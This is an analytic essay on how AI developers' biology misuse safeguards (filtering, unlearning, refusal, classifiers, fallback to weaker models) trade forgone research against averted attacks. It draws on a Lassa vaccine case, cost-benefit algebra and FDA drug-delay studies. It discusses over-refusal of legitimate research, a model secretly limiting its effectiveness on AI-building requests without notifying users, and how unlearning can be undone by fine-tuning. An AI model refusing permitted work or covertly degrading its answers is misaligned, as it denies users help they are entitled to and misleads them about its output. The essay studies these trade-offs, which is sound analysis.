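# Measuring lost research against prevented catastrophe in AI safeguards

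## What is lost and what is prevented when an AI model withholds knowledge

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use misuse safeguards to keep hazardous knowledge from users. In biology, these safeguards are mainly meant to prevent a rare and very large harm, above all an attack with a pathogen that someone made or modified with a model's help. The same knowledge is used in vaccine research, drug development, clinical work and teaching, so a safeguard also withholds some help that would have done good. Whether a safeguard is worth having depends on how the harm prevented compares with the benefit lost. Both are hard to measure because a prevented attack leaves no record, and research that went slower or never began mostly leaves none either. Developers and researchers count what they can, such as refusals, test scores and hours saved.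 It is an open question how far these counts can settle whether a safeguard is worth having, and in which direction the effects they miss bias decisions.

A small case from Nigeria illustrates most of the difficulty. Lassa fever is a viral haemorrhagic disease that people catch mainly from food or household objects contaminated with rat urine or droppings. After the disease resurged, Nigeria's federal government called on researchers to develop a vaccine. One who responded works in a laboratory that designs vaccines using bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The researcher used reverse vaccinology, which starts from the pathogen's genome and predicts by computer which fragments of its proteins (epitopes) the immune system will recognise. The researcher asked OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese system DeepSeek how the genetic diversity of the strains circulating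 in Nigeria should guide the choice of representative sequences. By the researcher's own account, ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and restricted their answers. DeepSeek answered and also helped design the epitopes, which the researcher now plans to display on phages and evaluate as a vaccine.

The two restrictions probably did little to hinder this researcher, because a third model, DeepSeek, supplied the help. They may also have prevented little harm, since DeepSeek would presumably have answered the same request from someone with worse intentions. A readily available substitute reduces both the research lost to a restriction and the harm the restriction prevents. How much it reduces them is unclear even here, since nobody yet knows whether the epitopes are any good or whether ChatGPT or Claude would have produced better ones.

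### Ways to withhold knowledge, and who bears the cost

Developers can make a model refuse in several ways, and users usually cannot see which one caused a refusal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes most of these methods and their limits in its issue brief *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

Developers filter data before training a model, using keyword searches or trained classifiers to find and leave out hazardous documents, such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens. The knowledge is then missing for every user, including virologists the developer would have trusted with it as well as would-be attackers. Users get a vaguer or wrong answer instead of a refusal that someone could log or complain about. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers struggle to remove everything dangerous without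 damaging useful biology, because vaccine work also relies on knowledge of pathogens and their sequences. It adds that a model may still acquire a dangerous capability by combining information from documents that each looked harmless.

Unlearning aims at the same result after training. The developer trains the model further on data that overwrite the chosen knowledge, or changes how the model represents that knowledge internally. The loss again affects every user, and developers estimate it as they do for filtering, by comparing test scores before and after. The protection is less secure, though. The Frontier Model Forum warns that modest effort, such as further training on a small dataset, may bring the knowledge back. That requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) or to a service for retraining it, and a student using a chat window has neither. When a determined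 user reverses unlearning this way, honest users are still left with the loss.

With trained refusal, the developer teaches the model to decline requests but leaves the knowledge in it. Developers show the model example requests with the responses they want, including refusals, and then reward it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. The people who lose help are those whose questions resemble dangerous ones, which in biology means people who work on dangerous organisms. They can at least see that they got no answer, and researchers can count such refusals with standard sets of questions.

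A provider filter is a separate classifier, often a smaller AI model, that checks the request, the answer or both and blocks whatever it classifies as dangerous. According to Anthropic's customer help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's filters check everything the main model reads, so a file or a search result can trigger one even if the user's own words would not. The company also charges for biology requests that the filter stops before any answer begins, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Because the knowledge remains in the model, the provider can relax the filter for chosen customers, and Anthropic invites life-science organisations to apply for such access. This shifts the burden onto researchers who lack a recognised institution or cannot easily prove that they belong to one.

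Fallback softens a block by sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable public models, passes biology requests that its filter flags to the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice of the switch, and that Opus should give a helpful answer to most of the legitimate requests the filter catches. The gap in capability between the two models is both what researchers lose and what attackers are denied. For an easy question there may be no gap, but for professional biology research it is large enough that Anthropic does not currently recommend Fable 5 for that work. The company describes Opus 5 as weaker than Fable 5 at long tasks that lead to novel discoveries.

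### Four outcomes, two of which never happen

A model either gives help or withholds it, and the help would do either good or harm. This makes four outcomes, which differ a good deal in who could ever observe them.

| Outcome | Who could observe it | When | Can anyone trace it to the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit realised: the model helps and good comes of it | The user, then readers or patients; the provider sees only the conversation | Minutes for an answer, years for a medicine | In part, if the user records what the model contributed |
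| Forgone benefit: the safeguard withholds help that would have done good | The user and the provider see a block; nobody sees the missing result | The block at once, the result never | The block, yes; the lost result, only by estimate |
| Harm suffered: the model helps and damage follows | Victims, health authorities, the public | After the event, perhaps long after | Only if investigators find the culprit and a record of the conversation survives |
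| Averted harm: the safeguard withholds help that would have led to damage | Nobody, except perhaps the would-be attacker | Never | The block, yes; the attack that did not follow, only by estimate |

Harm suffered is easier to measure than the other categories, but an attack can go unrecognized. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on how people had abused its models, discusses work on chikungunya, a naturally circulating virus spread by mosquitoes. The company notes that a deliberate release would be difficult to tell from a natural outbreak. Health authorities might count every patient and still miss both the attack and any part a model had played in it.

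Only some of the lost benefit is visible, depending on how knowledge is withheld. A refusal or a fallback notice gives the user something to report, but filtering the training data or secretly worsening answers does not. The Frontier Model Forum lists this last method, hidden throttling, as an experimental idea and warns that it could badly mislead legitimate users. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5. The company's documentation, as Simon Willison recounted on his weblog, disclosed that the model would limit its effectiveness on requests about building advanced AI models and would not notify the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and switched to visible fallback.

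Even when a refusal is visible, the loss that matters is the research result that would have followed, which people can only estimate. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told TIME for its article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that models could help scientists in places that lack certain skills do "valuable day-to-day work on diseases that are occurring in their countries". The Lassa researcher closely fits that description, but the benefit is an informed hope that no one has measured. The case for restriction is also a forecast. Anthropic's capability tests indicate that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor, but Anthropic acknowledges that such tests cannot show that anyone would ever use the capability to build a weapon.

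A line of arithmetic shows why neither side of the trade-off comes fully into view. Write H for harm and B for benefit, with 0 for the world without the safeguard and 1 for the world with it. The value of the safeguard is then

(H₀ − H₁) − (B₀ − B₁).

The first bracket is the averted harm and the second is the forgone benefit. While the safeguard is in place, people can observe H₁ and B₁ at best, but each bracket also needs a number from a world that did not happen. Dropping the safeguard would only change which number in each bracket they can observe. In the Lassa case, DeepSeek's help belongs in B₁, so the forgone benefit is the loss net of what the user obtained elsewhere. Any help that DeepSeek would give an attacker likewise belongs in H₁.

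Anthropic's own record suggests that even a provider that can read the conversations has trouble telling lost benefits from prevented harm. In the misuse report, Anthropic describes five biological research efforts whose users it banned. One researcher built an atlas of venom toxins, and software to optimise them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also covered paralytic targets. Anthropic banned the account for evading its regional restrictions, which doesn't settle what the research would have produced. The ban prevented harm if the work would have led to an incapacitating weapon, but lost a benefit if it would have led to a painkiller. Even with access to the exchanges, Anthropic wrote of the scientists in all five cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

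Sometimes even the user does not know what the work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A safeguard that relied on their stated purpose would have failed even if they had answered sincerely.

Press coverage tends to simplify these cases. ABC Audio's *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026) included the company's caveat about intent, but its headline suggests that the company averted harm. In three of the five cases, the classifier let the work through with little interference, and the bans came later. The cases are decent evidence that dual-use research (work that could serve either good or harmful ends) takes place on commercial models, but they don't show how much harm the bans averted, if any.

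### Size, probability, concentration and measurability

People arguing about safeguards often confuse four properties of outcomes. Size is how much good or damage an outcome does if it occurs. Probability is how likely it is to occur. Concentration is whether it falls on few people or many. Measurability is how well anyone can observe, count and attribute it to a cause. Size and probability together determine the expected harm or benefit. Concentration may matter for fairness, or for who gets heard, but it doesn't change that total. Measurability affects only how well people know the total, so a measurability asymmetry, where one side of a trade-off is easier to observe, count or attribute than the other, doesn't show which side is larger.

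Lassa fever shows that the four do not always occur together. Tribune Online's *Lassa fever deaths rise to 278 in 2026 as fatality rate climbs* (2026) gives the official Nigerian figures from January to 8 November: 278 deaths among 1,204 confirmed cases, up from 178 deaths in the same period of 2025. The confirmed cases came from 26 states and 122 local government areas. The toll is small compared with that of an engineered pandemic, but it is close to certain that people will die of the disease again next year. The deaths are scattered over many families and places, yet the national disease control agency publishes a count every week, so harm spread over many people can be measured well.

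The weekly count does not show which of the 278 people a vaccine would have saved, let alone how many deaths refusing a question might add by delaying one early step toward a vaccine. An engineered pandemic, by contrast, would be enormous and, one hopes, very improbable. Its victims would be more numerous and more widely scattered than those of Lassa fever, so the harm would not be concentrated. Governments would certainly count the dead if a pandemic happened, but there would be no deaths to count if a safeguard prevented it.

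### Wrong restriction and wrong permission

Drug regulation, the usual precedent in this debate, uses "false positive" and "false negative" in the opposite way from AI safety classifiers. A drug regulator starts from the assumption that a new medicine does not work or is not safe enough, and asks whether the evidence overturns it. Approving a bad drug is therefore a false positive (Type I error), and keeping a good drug off the market is a false negative (Type II error). A safety classifier is designed to detect danger, so a positive result is an alarm. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a false positive means that the classifier fires on content outside its scope, and a false negative means that it misses content within it. A classifier's false positive therefore corresponds to a regulator's false negative, because both keep back something good.

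A wrong restriction withholds help that would have done more good than harm, and a wrong permission gives help that does more harm than good. These terms avoid confusing the regulator's Type I error, which is a wrong permission, with the classifier's false positive, which is a wrong restriction. They also cover data filtering and unlearning, where "positive" makes little sense because no classifier screens requests.

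Neither term implies that somebody made a mistake. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would turn away many legitimate users. It explained that misuse could be catastrophic and that the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. The company knowingly accepted the many wrong restrictions that followed. Whether that tradeoff was worthwhile is a separate question from whether any single refusal did more harm than good.

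A developer's false positive rate can miss wrong restrictions, because the developer decides what the filter is meant to block. Anthropic cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, as an example of how beneficial and dangerous work overlap. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist who brought a similar project to Fable 5 today would be asking about toxicology and molecular design, which the filter is designed to block. The block would not count as an error, even if the project would have led to a valuable medicine. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the filter and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. The change mainly helped with everyday health questions, teaching and some clinical work, while professional drug development remained restricted.

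## When a gap in measurement biases a decision

When a developer decides how a model should treat a kind of request, the decision applies to everyone who sends it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, illustrates this with a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. If 1,000 people sent it, some might intend harm, but most would be curious or worried about safety, and the answer is easy to find online, so Anthropic concludes that Claude can probably answer. Anthropic also tells Claude to weigh the benefits of helping against the probability and severity of harm, and to consider whether its answer would make any difference to that harm. It tells Claude never to assume that an unhelpful response is automatically safe.

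### The decision rule

A little algebra makes this weighing exact. Let p be the share of requests that come from would-be attackers, u the added chance that the model's help leads an attacker to cause a harm, and H the size of that harm in dollars. Let b be the average net benefit to each other user. Helping with one request then has an expected harm of p·u·H and an expected benefit of (1 − p)·b, so the developer should restrict when

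p·u·H > (1 − p)·b.

The left side is the harm averted per request, and the right side is the benefit forgone. The rule weighs a dollar of harm the same as a dollar of benefit, however large the total, and assumes for now that a restriction stops everyone. Bayesian thresholds for approving drugs use a similar comparison. Break-even analysis finds the value of an unknown term at which the two sides are equal.

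Suppose, using invented numbers, that one request in a million comes from an attacker, the model's help raises that attacker's chance of success by 1 in 10,000, and a successful attack does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm from a million requests is then $1 trillion / 10,000 = $100 million, or $100 per request. If b, the benefit of each legitimate request, is $50, other users gain about $50 million and restriction is the better choice, but if b is $150, they gain about $150 million and it is not. A developer who underestimates b threefold, at $50 instead of $150, would therefore make the wrong decision.

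A threefold error is small in this field. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimated the danger from individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. He considered future AI systems that would enable another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help attackers with their plans. He estimated that, without further safeguards, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase he valued at about $100 billion. On those figures, a safeguard that removed all the added risk would be worth having if it cost less than $100 billion a year in forgone benefit. But his 90% range for the 14,000 deaths ran from 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250.

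Substitutes, such as DeepSeek in the Lassa case, shrink both u and b, because each measures only what the model adds beyond the next best tool. If both shrink in the same proportion, the decision stays the same but matters less. A substitute that serves one group better than the other can reverse the decision, as the last row of each half of this table shows.

| Situation (invented figures, per million requests) | Expected harm | Benefit to other users | Better choice |
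|---|---|---|---|
| b is $150, no substitute | $100 million | $150 million | Help |
| A substitute gives everyone 80% of the same help | $20 million | $30 million | Help |
| A substitute gives other users half the benefit and attackers nothing | $100 million | $75 million | Restrict |
| b is $50, no substitute | $100 million | $50 million | Restrict |
| A substitute gives attackers 80% of the same help and other users nothing | $20 million | $50 million | Help |

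A good textbook on the safe parts of a subject might have the effect in the third row. The last row could describe a company that forbids its scientists from sending unpublished data to a foreign AI provider, since an attacker would ignore such a rule.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) proposes a similar rule that allows for safeguards that stop only some requests, as most do. The rule multiplies two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use, or p·u·H divided by (1 − p)·b in the notation above. The Targetedness Ratio measures how much more a safeguard reduces misuse than legitimate use. For a filter that simply blocks, it is the share of attackers stopped divided by the share of other users stopped. A restriction is worth having when the product is above one. With b at $150, the Value Ratio is two thirds,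 so a blanket ban, which has a Targetedness Ratio of one, fails. A filter that stops 90% of attackers and 30% of everyone else has a Targetedness Ratio of three, so the product is two and the filter passes. However, those 90% of attackers might account for much less than 90% of the harm, because the most skilled attackers are probably the most likely to get past a filter.

### Noise, omission and substitution

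A term that is hard to measure does not by itself bias the decision. Suppose help is worth $150 per request and the developer's survey is equally likely to return $50 or $250. The survey is right on average, but half the time it leads to a wrong restriction. For another kind of help, worth $60, a survey equally likely to return $10 or $110 leads to a wrong permission half the time. This noise is costly, and a better survey may be worth paying for. But over many decisions the developer makes both kinds of mistake, with no predictable lean toward restriction or permission.

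This holds only if the estimate is right on average, and a sensible-looking middle guess often isn't. If u is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000, its average is about five times the middle guess of 1 in 10,000, so the expected harm is $505 per request instead of $100. A typical value of b is also too low if most requests are worth almost nothing and a few are worth a great deal. Using typical values in the rule therefore tends to understate both sides, especially the one with the more lopsided distribution.

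Omission is a more serious problem, because a term that is left out counts as zero. A decision-maker can easily make this mistake by dropping a rough estimate they distrust. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for common danger thresholds across AI companies, gives an example from cybercrime. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, whereas one estimate of worldwide damage is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the larger one covers more countries and includes spending on defence. Even so, a threshold based only on reported losses would leave out most of the harm and bias the decision towards permission.

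Developers can also miss harm when they test only one of the ways AI adds to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. It tentatively estimates that AI raises the risk in seven of nine scenarios, with no single factor accounting for the increase. A developer who tests only how much a model raises the chance of success estimates u, but misses any new attackers the model attracts (a higher p) and any extra damage (a higher H).

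*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier work on cyber risk for ignoring the help that models give to defenders. It proposes that developers score each request for defensive benefit as well as offensive risk. The formula that Anterola and colleagues use also has no benefit term. It multiplies attempts, chance of success and damage, then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI. They say the calculation is not meant to settle whether to release a model, but a developer who used it that way would be setting the benefit, b, to zero and would restrict too much. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. A committee with a dollar figure for benefits but no figure for biological harm could easily restrict too little.

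Leaving out a harm therefore pushes a decision toward permission, and leaving out a benefit pushes it toward restriction. The omission doesn't always change the decision. In the worked example, a developer who ignores a benefit of $50 restricts, which is right anyway, but one who ignores a benefit of $150 restricts wrongly.

Substitution occurs when people measure a proxy and then treat it as the thing they care about. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 homework questions worth $1 each and ten drug-design questions worth $10,000 each, and its engineers have time to fix only one of the two problems. If they go by the number of refusals, they will fix the homework problem, even though the blocked drug questions are worth 100 times as much in total. The 85% fall in biology fallbacks that Anthropic reported may have the same problem, since professional drug development stayed restricted. The direction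 of the bias depends on what the proxy leaves out, and the bias tends to grow once people have a reason to improve their score on the proxy.

### Rewards and the multitask model

Economists have a standard model of how such reasons work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a controversy over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The paper mentions a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 after giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

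In a simple version of the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The employer can measure the first, with some random error e, but cannot measure the second at all. The wage is

w = α(t₁ + e) + β,

where β is a fixed payment and α is the reward for measured output. The worker's personal cost depends only on total effort, t₁ + t₂. Moving an hour from the second task to the first therefore costs the worker nothing and brings in α. Whenever α is above zero, the worker spends every hour on the measured task. If the second task is essential, the employer does best to set α at zero and pay a fixed wage. The worker doesn't then stop working, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and, within that limit, will divide their time as the employer asks.

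The case for rewarding one task thus weakens as the tasks that compete with it become harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom found support for this in how firms pay people. Fast-food chains, for instance, let franchise owners keep at least 90% of sales but typically give the managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants no explicit incentive. They attribute the difference to the value of the business, which is hard to measure and belongs to the franchisee but not to the manager. The result holds only when the tasks compete for effort. If work on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task helps both.

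Suppose an AI company judges its safety team on incidents and its product team on user growth. When the safety team blocks another doubtful biology question, it slightly reduces the chance of an incident, and the research it prevents appears nowhere in its results. The model predicts that this team will restrict too much. The product team gains from every user who stays, while the small added risk of an attack will almost certainly not show up before its next review, so the model predicts that it will permit too much. Whether the company's safeguards are too strict or too loose then depends on which team has the final say. These predictions come from theory, and a team's professional pride or fear of a disaster could offset the bias.

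Even these two measures would miss much of what matters. User growth is a poor proxy for b, because it counts losing a virologist the same as losing someone who wanted a recipe. Catastrophic incidents are so rare that a careless safety team and an excellent one would probably both report none for years.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong rewards, and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weak ones. Splitting a company into a safety team and a product team follows this advice only loosely if both teams have numerical targets, because nobody is left to look after the outcomes that neither target covers. A closer application would have a third group, on fixed pay, estimate forgone research and averted attacks. The analogy is imperfect because the two teams' tasks aren't separate. Both depend on a single setting, the strictness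 of the filter, so a team that loosens it undoes the other's work.

### Heavy tails on both sides

All this assumes that a better estimate of b could change the decision, which it could not if the expected harm came mostly from extremely rare and extremely large attacks. Suppose an attack with ten times the damage is always 100 times less likely. In the worked example, $10 trillion attacks then add $10 per request to the original $100, $100 trillion attacks add $1, and the total never passes $112. If an attack with ten times the damage is only five times less likely, the additions are $200, $400 and so on, doubling each time. In such a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average, so it hardly matters whether b is $50 or $150.

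The economist Martin Weitzman made this kind of argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). When we know too little to put narrow enough limits on possible damage, he argued, the heavy tail can matter more to policy than how steeply economists discount the future. His "dismal theorem", as Nordhaus (2010) summarises it, goes further and holds that, under limited conditions, society's expected loss from improbable disasters is indefinitely large and standard cost-benefit analysis cannot be applied.

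In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions fail in a wide range of uncertain situations. Weitzman (2011) replied that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks the two disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities should count in political decisions.

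An unlimited expected loss would be of little use in deciding about AI safeguards, because it would also justify closing libraries if they raised the risk at all. But the damage has a limit unless one also counts future generations. At the roughly $8 million per death that Righetti's figures imply, killing everyone alive would cost about $70 quadrillion, which is fewer than five tenfold increases from the original $1 trillion. If attacks become five times less likely with each tenfold increase in damage, the total expected loss is about $3,100 per request. That is still some 20 times larger than a benefit of $150, so the objection doesn't depend on an infinite loss. It would require evidence that the likelihood of attacks really falls that slowly as the damage grows.

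How much rare, extreme harms matter in biology depends on whether extinction is a real possibility. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compares the historical benefits of science with forecasts of the harm from engineered pandemics. Clancy calculated that if civilisation would survive, the benefits outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15% a year to mortality. The best forecasts he found were well below that. If civilisation might end, the answer depends on whose forecast one believes. He relied on a tournament between subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on short-term questions. The experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times higher than the superforecasters' did. With the experts' figures, one version of his model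 implies that it is better not to speed up science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. A gap that large would matter far more than any improvement in measuring what researchers lose to a filter. However, Clancy studied science as a whole, and AI help with biology might have a very different balance of benefit and risk.

Forgone medical progress may have a heavy tail too. Suppose ordinary users gain $50 per request and one request in ten million also leads to a discovery worth $1 billion that nobody would otherwise have made. The discoveries add an average of $100 per request, which raises b to $150 and reverses the decision in the worked example. A survey of 1,000 users would almost certainly miss them. Clancy estimates average returns, which could come from a few discoveries or many, so his work does not settle whether research benefits have a heavy tail.

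The tournament suggests that medicine faces rare disasters of its own. The superforecasters' median chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 4%, compared with 3.62% for a non-engineered pathogen. The experts' figures were 10.25% and 8.14%. A safeguard that slows work on vaccines could therefore leave people more exposed to a catastrophe about as likely as the one it is meant to prevent. How much more exposed depends on what the blocked help would have contributed.

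The two tails still differ because a medicine that a safeguard delays can arrive later, so the loss is usually the harm done in the meantime, whereas nothing can make up for extinction. This favours restriction when extinction is a serious possibility. The difference matters much less for a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity, because people who die waiting for a vaccine are lost as permanently as the victims of an attack.

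## Deaths from delayed drugs: the argument and its evidence

For half a century, economists and doctors have argued that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug, approves too few drugs, too late, because the public blames it for the harm drugs do but not for the deaths that missing drugs would have prevented. People who die waiting for a drug are rarely recorded as victims of the delay. The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary for the Foundation for Economic Education, that they lie in an "invisible graveyard".

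### The argument step by step

The idea is older than drug regulation. In *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen* (1850), the French economist Frédéric Bastiat described a shopkeeper who pays six francs to replace a broken window. Onlookers see the glazier's earnings and conclude the breakage was good for trade, but overlook the shoes or the book the shopkeeper would have bought instead.

The argument is that victims of a harmful drug are easier to identify than victims of a delayed one. If patients fall ill after taking a harmful drug the FDA approved, their doctors and families can name the cause. But when the FDA delays a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. Reporters and politicians therefore attack officials for harmful approvals but not for delays, so officials who value their careers demand more evidence than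 patients' interests would justify.

In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised its approvals had been too frequent to count. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page by critics of the agency, quotes an example from Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s his team was ready to approve human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The story is good evidence of a motive to delay but weaker evidence of harm, since the FDA approved the insulin in October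 1982, about five months after the application.

Critics add that a mistaken restriction usually lasts longer than a mistaken approval. Doctors keep observing patients after a drug is approved, so a mistaken approval tends to come to light. Tabarrok points out that a mistaken restriction usually stands because nobody gathers further evidence on a drug that can't be sold.

All this could be true without the FDA being too strict, because drug companies press it to be less strict, and so do patients when they organise. The argument therefore needs evidence about the drugs themselves.

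### What the 1962 amendments cost

Until 1962, an American drug company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. The Kefauver-Harris amendments removed the time limit and also required proof that the drug worked. Congress passed them after thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects in Europe, although the FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the old law.

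Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, compared the number of new drugs introduced before and after the amendments. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs containing a compound never sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced under the old law, he fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 a year, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

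The loss from having fewer new drugs depends on how useful the missing ones would have been, so Peltzman estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. The drugs introduced in one year before the amendments gave buyers $51.9 million of surplus annually, compared with $9.9 million for those introduced in one year afterwards. The difference of $42 million recurs for as long as the drugs would have stayed in use. At a discount rate of 10%, its present value is $420 million.

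That figure would be too high if advertising had fooled the earlier buyers. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would drop a drug once they found it did not work, so he compared sales one year and four years after launch. The drugs launched just before the amendments held 8.3% of their markets at both points. He inferred from small changes in price that buyers had wasted only about $0.4 million in the first year. He finally estimated a net loss of $300 million to $400 million a year from reduced innovation. He then added the effect of slightly higher prices and likened the total to a tax of 5% to 10% on all prescriptions.

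Peltzman also checked whether experts had been better at avoiding ineffective drugs, and found that they had apparently just been slower to adopt new ones. Hospitals often bought from lists drawn up by specialists. The pre-1962 drugs made up 5.6% of the relevant hospital sales after one year, compared with 14.0% outside hospitals, but after four years the shares were 11.8% and 13.6%. The American Medical Association's published evaluations were less favourable to his case. Using them, he classed 8 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 as ineffective or unproven, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the amendments prevented $100 million to $150 million of waste a year. He thought the true saving was less than half that, because doctors gradually abandoned the poor drugs.

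A before-and-after study has trouble separating a law's effects from those of other changes at the time. Peltzman's equation included demand for drugs but not the number of promising discoveries left to make, and it used only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments, although the equation accounted for most of that decline. A comparison with Britain gives Peltzman some support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. If promising discoveries had simply become scarcer everywhere, the ratio should not have halved.

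Peltzman's assumption that doctors learn from experience is harder to defend. Many patients get better without treatment, and others die despite a drug that works, so a doctor who sees a few dozen cases may never notice whether the drug helped. Steady sales could then mean that a useless drug kept its reputation. His estimate also covered new compounds and left out combinations of existing drugs, which made up most of the other products launched before 1962 and which the medical association criticised extensively. A later official review found roughly 1,000 of about 3,400 products from before the amendments ineffective, so buyers had probably wasted more than his figures suggest.

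McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on Peltzman's study in the same journal two years later. The political scientist David Seidman described the reception of such attempts to weigh the costs and benefits of drug regulation as "exceedingly chilly". Some later advocates also draw conclusions that the study can't support. Peltzman measured money spent on ordinary drugs and warned that his method was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial ones, which he treated in a separate work. His estimate therefore provides little evidence of how many people died.

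### Counting deaths from the delay of beta-blockers

The best-known attempt to count the deaths concerns beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen. In November 1981, the FDA approved one of them, timolol, to prevent deaths among people who had survived a heart attack. By then, European doctors had been using several beta-blockers for years. William Wardell, the clinical pharmacologist who had supplied Peltzman's British figures, estimated that about 10,000 Americans a year had died for lack of them.

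An estimate of this kind multiplies the number of patients who would have taken the drug each year by the reduction in their risk of death and the length of the delay. The reduction in risk has the strongest evidence of the three. A Norwegian trial published in April 1981 randomly assigned 1,884 heart attack survivors to timolol or a placebo and followed them for an average of 17 months. In the placebo group, 152 of 939 patients died (16.2%), compared with 98 of 945 on timolol (10.4%). At that rate, treating 100,000 survivors prevents about 5,800 deaths, and preventing 10,000 deaths a year requires treating about 172,000 new patients a year.

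The trial also shows why Peltzman's assumption about experience is doubtful. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect about three deaths without timolol and two with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

It is much less certain that 172,000 patients would have taken the drug. Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reported in 1997 that only 21% of eligible elderly patients in New Jersey received a beta-blocker after a heart attack between 1987 and 1992, long after the FDA approved timolol. If the same share had applied earlier, the loss would have been about 2,100 lives a year instead of 10,000. American doctors could also have prescribed propranolol, a similar drug that the FDA had approved for other heart conditions in the late 1960s. Timolol's approval therefore affected patients' access to treatment less than it affected what companies could advertise and what doctors believed.

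The length of the delay is also in dispute. Critics can date it from 1975, when an international trial suggested that another beta-blocker, practolol, saved lives after heart attacks. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use soon afterwards. A defender of the FDA would date the delay from the Norwegian results, seven months before the approval. Six years at 10,000 deaths a year is 60,000 deaths, about 50 times the 1,200 or so that result from seven months at 2,100 a year. Both sides can accept the same trial and still differ by this much.

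Harm from an approved drug can be just as hard to see. Merck's painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common in the older people who took it, so no family could know whether the drug had caused a particular heart attack. In 2005, David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues combined the added risk found in trials with the number of prescriptions. They estimated that Vioxx had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The beta-blocker estimate used the same kind of calculation. The argument's assumption that victims are identifiable fits thalidomide, which caused rare and distinctive injuries, much better than it fits a drug that makes a common disease more common.

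### How much doubt to accept

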